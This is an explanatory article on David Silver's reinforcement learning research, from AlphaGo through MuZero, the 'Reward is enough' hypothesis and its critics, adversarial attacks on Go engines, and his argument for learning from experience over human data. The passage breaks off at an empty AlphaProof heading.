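# David Silver on reward, learning from experience and the goals of AI systems

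## Who is David Silver, and what did his game-playing systems show?

David Silver is a computer scientist who led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. He studied computer science at Cambridge and then programmed video games for five years. He came to reinforcement learning when he read the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and he asked Sutton to supervise a doctorate on computer Go in Alberta. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, counts him among the first employees of DeepMind, the AI company that started in 2010 and now belongs to Google. Silver is also a professor at University College London, where he has lectured on reinforcement learning.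 His departure from Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence became public in January 2026, and he kept his university post.

Silver argues that maximising reward can produce general intelligence, that AI must learn from its own experience to go beyond what people know, and that rewards measured in the world could help keep such AI working towards its intended goals. Much of his confidence comes from game-playing programs he and his colleagues built between 2014 and 2019, each needing less human input than the one before.

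### Reinforcement learning, by way of Go

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards the goal.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can capture enemy stones by completely surrounding them. For a Go-playing agent, the environment is the board and the opponent, and an action is a move. The designer can set the reward at 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent is trained to maximise the return, which is the total reward over time. In many problems designers give later rewards less weight, but here the only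 nonzero reward comes at the end, so the return is just +1 or −1.

The agent learns a policy and a value function. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. On a given board, for example, it might play one move with probability 30% and another with probability 10%. Its value function estimates the return it can expect from a situation. If the agent wins 80% of its games from some position and loses the rest, the value of that position is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The value function matters because the reward comes so late. A program that loses after 200 moves gets a single reward of −1, which doesn't show which move caused the loss. A good value function would help identify that move because its estimate would drop right after the blunder.

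Computers could not judge positions in Go. Programmers could write rules for scoring a chess position, but nobody knew how to turn a strong Go player's sense of the board into code. Go also has around 10^170 positions, far too many to search. In *David Silver*, an April 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver recalled that in 2000 the strongest Go program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

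### AlphaGo and Move 37

AlphaGo used two neural networks to judge moves and positions. DeepMind's researchers trained the first, a policy network, to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They trained the second, a value network, to predict who would win when the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo combined both with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team used human games to get the project moving faster, but had aimed from the start to build a system that learned for itself.

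AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. The match against Lee is best known for the 37th move of the second game, when AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a move diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to use this move only on the third or fourth line. Human commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to AlphaGo's win. Silver saw Move 37 as a clear case of a computer being creative, in the sense of finding something useful that people had not known.

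Silver had predicted a 4–1 score because, in about one test game in five, AlphaGo had developed what the team called a "delusion", a gap in its knowledge that made it misjudge a position for tens of moves. Lee found such a gap in the fourth game, with a sequence that AlphaGo had not predicted, and won.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The system learned without any human games, by playing against itself and training on the results, a method called self-play.

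AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with parameters θ. The network takes in a board position s, with its recent history, and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate of the final result for the player whose turn it is. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

To choose a move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one walks down the tree of possible moves, and at every step it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has not tried much:

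U = k × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Early on, the network's probabilities guide the search. As the number of visits grows, the bonus shrinks and the results guide it instead. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that value to update the averages for every move along the path.

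The program then turns the visit counts into a second list of move probabilities, π. Because π reflects lookahead, it usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program picks its move from π and repeats the search for the next position. It also adds some random noise to the search so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Each stored position then receives a value z, which is +1 if the player whose turn it was won the game and −1 if that player lost.

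Training then adjusts the network to shrink this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The second is smallest when p matches π. The third, weighted by a small constant c, keeps the parameters small so that the network does not just memorise its data. Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and gave one move a probability of 0.2, the search used 960 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, and the player won. Then π for the move is 0.6, and training pulls p up towards 0.6. The value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training pulls v up too.

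A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to copy. This loop isn't circular, because the rules of the game determine z, the game's result, independently of the network's evaluations. As a further check, every 1,000 training steps the team played the new network against the best one so far in 400 games. If the new network won more than 55% of them, it replaced the previous best and generated the next games.

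AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the earlier version used 48. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games, and the resulting program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

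The 100–0 score overstates what dropping human data achieved, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measured two changes in network design and found that each added roughly 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it shared the new design and learning algorithm but began from human games and kept some hand-built features. The paper's best evidence that better imitation of people doesn't guarantee better play comes from a network of the same design that the team trained purely to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

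During training, the program rediscovered common human corner sequences, then replaced some of them with its own variations. It learned "ladders" late, even though these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Two months later came AlphaZero, a more general version of the same algorithm. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used it on chess, on shogi (Japanese chess) and again on Go. They removed the tricks that exploited the symmetry of the Go board and changed the target from the probability of winning to the expected result, since chess games can end in draws. Apart from the amount of exploration noise, the settings were the same for all three games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each:

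| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in under two, though it had 5,000 chips generating games in parallel. It examined only 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but made up the difference by better choosing which positions to examine.

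AlphaZero was still given the rules of each game, which its search used to work out what the board would look like after each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans without being given the rules. It learns a model, a part of the agent that predicts what will happen next. The model turns the current board or screen into an internal state and learns to update that state for each imagined action, keeping whatever information helps the agent plan. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new best result on a standard set of Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to use. Silver considered this a necessary step because agents outside games are not given the rules of the world.

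### What Silver took from it

Beforehand, Silver put the odds that self-play alone would work at about 50–50. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he began his explanation of why it did with AlphaGo's delusions. Errors in a complex system come from many places, including the human data, so designers cannot remove them all by hand. The system has to correct them itself, by playing on, losing a game it had expected to win, and adjusting. If that process can correct a strong player's errors, Silver reasoned, it should also be able to take a system from random play to the top level.

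Silver saw no limit to AlphaZero's improvement short of perfect play. He made a falsifiable prediction that someone who ran AlphaZero with much more computing power would beat the old version 100–0, that someone else would do the same to that version a few years later, and that this would continue for at least his lifetime. He also argued that knowledge put in by designers makes a system brittle and ties it to one task, so removing it lets the same algorithm work elsewhere. He pointed to other teams that had already used AlphaZero's methods in chemical synthesis and quantum computing.

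Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who similarly thought the results showed that reinforcement learning could do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

Fridman asked whether correcting one error might create another. Silver agreed that it does, but he pointed to a mathematical guarantee for two-player games like Go. If the system could store every position in a table, self-improvement would lead to the best possible play against a perfect opponent. No computer can store 10^170 positions, so a real program has to generalise from the positions it has encountered, and the guarantee does not cover that.

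### Was the slate really blank?

The DeepMind papers describe their programs as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the programs had a good deal built in. He treats a mind as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero began with tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and convolutional layers, a network design that recognises the same pattern wherever it appears. People chose all of these, and they also decided to drop the symmetry tricks used for Go when it came to chess, where the tricks would have done harm.

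Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which was not given the rules of its games and did not use tree search. He suspected that the Atari player could not have mastered Go. If he was right, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from what its designers built in. He concluded that the results showed what such methods could do in two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but showed little about anything else.

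Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules, the grid and the board's symmetries among the things AlphaGo Zero was given, so the argument is over how much these matter. Later work strengthened Silver's position somewhat. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, and MuZero planned without being given the rules and used one algorithm for both Atari and board games. Both systems still used tree search, though. Each algorithm could learn different games but had to be trained afresh for every one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that an AlphaZero network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

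AlphaGo Zero also became part of an older argument about how fast AI might improve. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky took how simple the program was and how quickly it improved as evidence that a single laboratory could pull far ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system, such as the human brain, needs to be.

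### The holes that self-play left

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) put Silver's account to a harder test in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They set out to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, without playing good Go. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and it learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for beating that copy. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its internals.

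The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet it plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

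For most of a losing game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. KataGo has the same kind of delusion as AlphaGo, even though it had never seen a human game and had gone through very long self-correction. This also fits poorly with a lesson Silver drew from the last game against Lee, when his team wrongly believed that AlphaGo was misjudging the board. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that designers have to trust a system once its judgement exceeds their own. But an amateur who knew about the ring and was watching KataGo lose would have judged the board more accurately than the program did.

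The result counts against the idea that self-play finds and repairs its own errors, since these rings apparently came up too rarely in self-play for the program to learn to handle them. It does not refute Silver's narrower 100–0 prediction, which is about whether newer versions beat older ones. A program can get stronger every year against normal opponents and still have a weakness that none of them exploits.

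Could more training close the hole? KataGo's developer tried from December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, it was back to 47% against a May 2023 version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence again and added two more:

- **More practice on ring positions.** A new adversary still beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.
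- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the result. The last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A fresh one, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that does not share its built-in assumptions about local patterns, and trained it from scratch by self-play. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

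The defences made attacks harder, and training against a fixed adversary worked well. But none of them produced a player that could handle new versions of the ring, which human beginners can learn to spot. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the problem, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and blind spots has little reason to explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly at unexploitable play, but did not test either on Go. If they are right, more rounds of the self-correction Silver described would not be enough without opponents that do not share the program's mistakes.

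## Is maximising reward enough to produce intelligence?

AlphaZero's only reward was the result of each game, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go programmers had tackled as separate problems. *Reward is enough* (2021) used AlphaZero as its main example of the much broader idea that one simple reward in a rich enough world could account for intelligence in general. Silver wrote the paper with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at DeepMind at the time.

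### Three claims about reward

Debates about the paper often run together three claims, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which predates the paper, holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward number. This is a claim about what rewards can express, so a sensible goal that no reward can express would refute it.

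"Reward is enough" proposes the hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. The hypothesis assumes that the agent already has a reward and concerns what it takes to collect a lot of it.

Silver and his co-authors also conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. This conjecture could be false even if the reward-is-enough hypothesis is true. For example, maximising reward in the human world might well require language, but people might be unable to build an algorithm that learns language by trial and error.

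### The squirrel and the pebble collector

Suppose a squirrel acts to minimise its hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and find them again later. It may also need to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. So a single goal requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. The squirrel doesn't need a separate reward for remembering where it buried the nuts, because remembering helps it avoid hunger.

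Silver and colleagues hypothesise that abilities will arise as by-products of pursuing some other goal, without anyone rewarding them directly. This makes the hypothesis more than a truism, because a designer can get almost any single behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for every object a program identifies correctly.

"Reward is enough" takes the idea furthest with an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first the agent needs only to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it would have to find beaches and learn how tides move pebbles. To collect more still, it might persuade people to help, quarry stone to shape new pebbles, or set up a company. On this view, an agent needs intelligence mostly because the world is complex, and many different rewards would produce it, though the choice of reward matters a great deal for what the agent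 does with its abilities.

Silver and his co-authors argue that maximising a single reward could also produce general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. An animal that seeks only to eat or reproduce still has to forage, fight and flee as its circumstances change. A machine whose only goal was to keep its battery charged might need just as wide a range of subgoals. They argue that learning to predict observations would not be enough, because an agent can't choose its actions from predictions alone.

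In the paper, Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. A good reward-maximising agent may require algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. They also argue that an agent can learn from everything it observes as well as from reward, for instance by building a model of the world or by watching other agents. This is their reply to some readers' worry that a single number carries too little information to learn from.

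### Is the thesis too vague to test?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at a goal by reward. Roitblat objects that they then only rename intelligence when they explain it by reward, like the character in Molière who says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

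The charge holds for intelligence in the abstract. It is weaker for particular abilities, because nobody defines memory or language in terms of reward. The claim that a hungry squirrel needs a memory for places, for example, is about squirrels and forests, and it could turn out to be false. But the general hypothesis is hard to test. If an agent collected plenty of reward and never developed language, a defender could reply that its environment didn't demand language. If it collected little reward, the reply could be that it wasn't a good enough agent. Silver and colleagues don't specify in advance which environments demand which abilities, so almost no single result could count against the hypothesis.

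Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among options that something else supplies. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. Like Marcus, he points to what people built into AlphaZero, which chose among legal moves and never had to learn that it was playing a game.

Silver and colleagues partly accept this. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, so some knowledge must come first, from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. But selection can produce something new when simple actions combine into long sequences. AlphaGo's designers gave it the legal moves but not the idea behind Move 37. Roitblat also demands something harder, that a general intelligence form its own representations of problems. MuZero does this in part, though people still chose its tasks and set them up.

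### Can one signal train a whole mind?

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021), an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, imagines designing the brain of a songbird, given a mechanism that already judges how good a song sounds. If better songs bring more reward, a bad singer gets little out of practising, although bad singers need practice most. If worse songs bring more reward, the bird will practise but learn to sing badly. Byrnes writes that evolution solved this with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for good singing, while the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song is still bad.

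A bird that maximised its return over a whole lifetime could in principle manage with one reward signal, since singing badly in practice now leads to better songs later. But it would have to learn that connection, and a young bird has never experienced the benefit.

Byrnes' other example is about wishful thinking. Ned is camping in the outback when he hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Suppose every part of his brain now changes to make this kind of experience less likely. Ned becomes less keen on camping there, which is sensible. He also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify that shape as a spider. To avoid this, perception has to learn from whether it was accurate, regardless of whether what he saw was pleasant.

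AlphaGo Zero's value estimates already worked this way, since the network gained nothing by expecting to win a lost position.

Byrnes thinks the paper blurs two meanings of reward. If reward means reproductive success over many generations, the thesis is trivial, because evolution did produce human intelligence. If it means the signal that trains a brain during one life, he considers the thesis mostly false for animals, since much of the brain learns from other signals or does not learn at all. He expects the reply that a system with several parts and signals is still just a more sophisticated RL agent.

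Silver and colleagues allow for that reply. They write that an agent may split its task into subproblems such as prediction, and that its internal reward may differ from its designers' goal. This preserves the hypothesis in a weaker form, in which reward still defines success for the agent as a whole but is no longer enough to train each of its parts.

### One number for conflicting aims

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected to reducing everything an agent is meant to pursue to a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew's team replied that fixed weights rule out some compromises between objectives.

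Suppose an agent has two aims and three options. The first number in each pair measures how well the option serves one aim, and the second how well it serves the other. The designer gives the first aim a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second aim the rest:

| Option | Weighted score | Smaller of the two values |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10w | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

Whatever w is, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so the compromise, which scores 4, never wins. A designer who wants a reasonable result on both aims can instead score each option by the smaller of its two values, which ranks (4, 4) first. That score is also a single number, so the example shows a problem with fixed weights, not with single numbers in general.

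But an agent that faces this choice every day could alternate between the extremes and average (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both aims. So (4, 4) is the better choice only if both aims matter on every occasion. Also, if the two values build up over many steps, the reward for each step has to be the increase in the smaller total so far. To calculate that, the agent has to keep track of both totals.

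Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology, noting that animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and much else. The brain may value these in something like a common currency, but the weight it gives each one changes, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) answers that shifting weights alone do not rule out a single reward, because the reward can depend on a state that includes the animal's hunger.

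Vamplew and colleagues grant that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that an agent with one overall reward could develop several internal ones, as animals did under natural selection. Their better argument is that an agent that learns about each aim separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas one that receives only the total reward has to learn again. They therefore want designers to specify the separate aims from the start.

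### A goal that an ordinary reward cannot express

In standard RL theory, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. Researchers call this a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks such a reward can express. Those colleagues included Singh and Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough* with Silver.

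One way to define a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if it makes all of these policies optimal and every other policy worse. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no Markov reward does this.

A very small environment is enough to show it. It has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Either action takes the agent to the other state, so it goes back and forth for ever. The goal is to use the same action in both states, no matter which. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards on the right. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. Starting on the left, one round trip is worth:

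| Policy | Acceptable? | Value of a round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in both states | yes | L₁ + γR₁ |
| 2 in both states | yes | L₂ + γR₂ |
| 1 on the left, 2 on the right | no | L₁ + γR₂ |
| 2 on the left, 1 on the right | no | L₂ + γR₁ |

The full return is this value times a constant that is the same for all four policies. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal and each has value V, so their values add up to 2V. The two unacceptable policies together contain the same four rewards, so their values also add up to 2V. Neither value can exceed V, the highest possible value, so both must equal V. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

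Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, as long as both have to beat the others. If both did, their values would add up to more than the others' values, but the two sums are equal. In Abel and colleagues' own example, the agent has to take a *different* action in each state, which is the same problem with the action names swapped in one state.

The team drew random tasks in small environments, 200 at a time, and nearly every batch included some that no Markov reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward that expresses a given task or reports that none exists.

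### What memory changes

The impossible goal becomes easy to express if the reward can depend on the past. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise. If the state includes the previous action, this reward is Markov again, and ordinary RL algorithms can use it.

Researchers do this more generally with "reward machines", small programs that keep just enough memory to work out the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining task in which the agent earns 1 for arriving at the market if it has collected gold, and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Arriving looks the same in both cases, so the machine has to record what the agent picked up. Longer memories take more computation, and *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for the smallest addition to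 the state that still allows step-by-step evaluation.

In *Reward is enough*, the environment can base the agent's reward on the whole history of their interaction. The impossibility proof therefore applies to the standard kind of reward, but not to this broader kind.

### When does the reward hypothesis hold?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The preferences must meet five conditions:

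1. Completeness: the goal ranks any two prospects or treats them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

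If all five hold, and only then, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is a Markov reward and γ(t) is the factor from the fifth condition. The same-action goal breaks that condition. After action 1 on the left, action 1 is better on the right, and after action 2 it is worse. An earlier step may shrink a preference but must not reverse it.

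The other four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history. The reward for a new step is then the value of the history with that step minus the value of the history without it, and these differences add up to the value of the whole history. But the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may need to remember everything that has happened.

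Some sensible goals may not meet even these four conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the completeness condition rules out the view that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared.

Independence fails for goals that set a limit on an average. Suppose a delivery firm wants to maximise profit while keeping average pollution at or below 5. Its fast route earns 10 and pollutes 6, its slow route earns 5 and pollutes 5, and making no deliveries earns and pollutes nothing. The firm prefers the slow route because the fast one breaks the limit. But if it makes no deliveries half the time, the fast route gives an average profit of 5 and pollution of 3, while the slow one gives 2.5 and 2.5. Both are now within the limit, so the firm prefers the fast route. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that constrained goals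 can fall outside their account. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* applies the point to animals whose drives set minimum levels.

Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no benefit can justify any risk of it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such a goal needs a reward with two ranked parts, where the agent compares safety first and looks at the rest only to break ties. A large penalty is not enough. If a good outcome is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and disaster is worth −M, then a gamble with a probability ε of disaster and otherwise a good outcome is worth (1 − ε) − εM. That is above 0 whenever ε is less than 1/(M + 1), so for any finite penalty some risk is small enough to take. Few people live by so strict a rule, which would stop them from driving to the shops because they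 would have to give up any benefit for even a tiny gain in safety.

So the reward hypothesis holds for a large and well-defined class of goals, but fails for some goals that people might reasonably have. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several alternatives that can express more than Markov rewards, including constraints and strict priorities. They suggest that researchers may have settled on the usual form of reward partly because it makes calculation easy.

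These limits do little to weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The pebble collector's goal is easy to write as a reward, and the skills it needs to collect pebbles don't depend on whether other goals are easy to write that way. The limits matter more to someone who wants to build an RL agent for any purpose people might have, because designers could only approximate some of those purposes with a reward.

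### Does achieving goals require knowledge of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come closer to addressing how abilities arise. They consider an agent that can take on many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover a model of its environment from its choices alone.

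The method is to give the agent a choice of two incompatible subgoals. The one it goes for shows which it is more likely to achieve. With enough of these choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that does well on long tasks must therefore have learned how its world works, whatever its design. The team proved that no useful model can be recovered this way from agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though the models recovered from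 the latter are less accurate.

This theorem supports Silver's side by proving that success at achieving goals requires a particular ability, which *Reward is enough* does not prove. But the proof assumes an agent that is good at many goals, and the pebble collector has only one. To extend the proof to the pebble collector, someone would have to show that maximising one reward in a rich world takes competence at many subgoals, which Silver and his co-authors argue but have not proved. The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent, so it does not support the conjecture that trial and error would produce such an agent.

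## Why does Silver want AI to learn from experience instead of human data?

Even if maximising reward can produce intelligence, an agent needs something to learn from. Today's best-known AI systems, large language models (LLMs), first learn to predict a huge body of mostly human-written text, which is called pretraining, and are then trained further for particular uses. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argued that human data cannot take AI much further, and that agents will have to produce most of their own data by acting and observing the results.

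### From human data to experience

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, RL agents such as AlphaZero mastered games and other closed problems with exact rewards. This approach never extended to open-ended real-world problems, where rewards are much harder to define. In the era of human data, a single LLM can write poems, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, but researchers largely gave up AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Agents in the era of experience would combine that ability with the breadth of LLMs.

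Imitating humans can bring a system to a competent human level, but further progress needs more good data, and Silver and Sutton wrote that developers had already used most of it or soon would. They called progress from human data alone "demonstrably slowing", though they gave no measurements. More human data also would not contain undiscovered theorems or technologies. An improving agent therefore needs data that improves with it. Self-play provides this in Go, because the agent's opponent gets stronger whenever the agent does. Silver and Sutton expect interaction with the world to provide it in other domains.

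*Welcome to the Era of Experience* extends *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. The paper raises a similar doubt about relying on human data. But pretraining is also a general method that improves with computing power, so the Bitter Lesson alone could equally support LLMs. It supports learning from experience instead only if human data runs short or holds a system back.

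### What such agents would do

An LLM typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously from a "stream" of experience that lasts for months or years. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and activity over many months and change its advice when the trends change. It could also accept a short-term drawback for a later benefit, which a system trained only to give a good immediate answer is not rewarded for doing.

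These agents would also act on the world directly, by running code, operating computers, pointing a telescope or controlling a laboratory robot. Some LLM-based agents already ran code and operated computers in 2025, so the proposal partly extends an existing trend.

Silver and Sutton's most speculative argument is that a system that learns from experience might find a better way to reason than LLMs do. LLMs reason by writing out steps in human language, and Silver and Sutton doubt that this is the most efficient way to think. They also worry that a system trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton argue that an AI would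 have to do the same. They suggest that the agent learn a model of its world, as MuZero does, and correct it whenever a prediction is wrong.

### The cake nobody baked

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs and their judgements supply the reward. Silver and Sutton object that these people usually judge an output, such as a cake recipe, before anyone knows its consequences.

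Suppose an agent proposes a plain sponge and an odd-sounding beetroot cake. Raters read both recipes, and 90% of them prefer the sponge. Developers commonly turn such choices into a reward by training a second network to give each output a score r, so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

To match the 90%, the sponge must score ln 9, or about 2.2, more than the beetroot cake. RL then pushes the agent towards recipes like the sponge. If people who ate both cakes would have preferred the beetroot one, the agent can't learn this, because nobody baked it. Further training only makes the agent better at writing recipes that look good to raters.

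If the reward came from people who had eaten the cakes, the beetroot recipe would win. People would still supply the reward, but they would be reporting a cake's effect on them instead of predicting it. Move 37 is a real example of the same problem. Raters scoring AlphaGo's moves one by one would probably have marked it down, as the commentators did, but AlphaGo won the game, so the move was rewarded.

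The argument is sound, but the limit is higher than it may seem. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so RLHF can train a model to give better answers than its raters could write, though not better than they can judge. The argument also applies only where human opinion sets the reward. In mathematics and programming, developers were already basing rewards on programs that check a final answer or run tests on code, a method known as RL with verifiable rewards. Silver and Sutton count this work among the first signs of the new era.

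### AlphaProof

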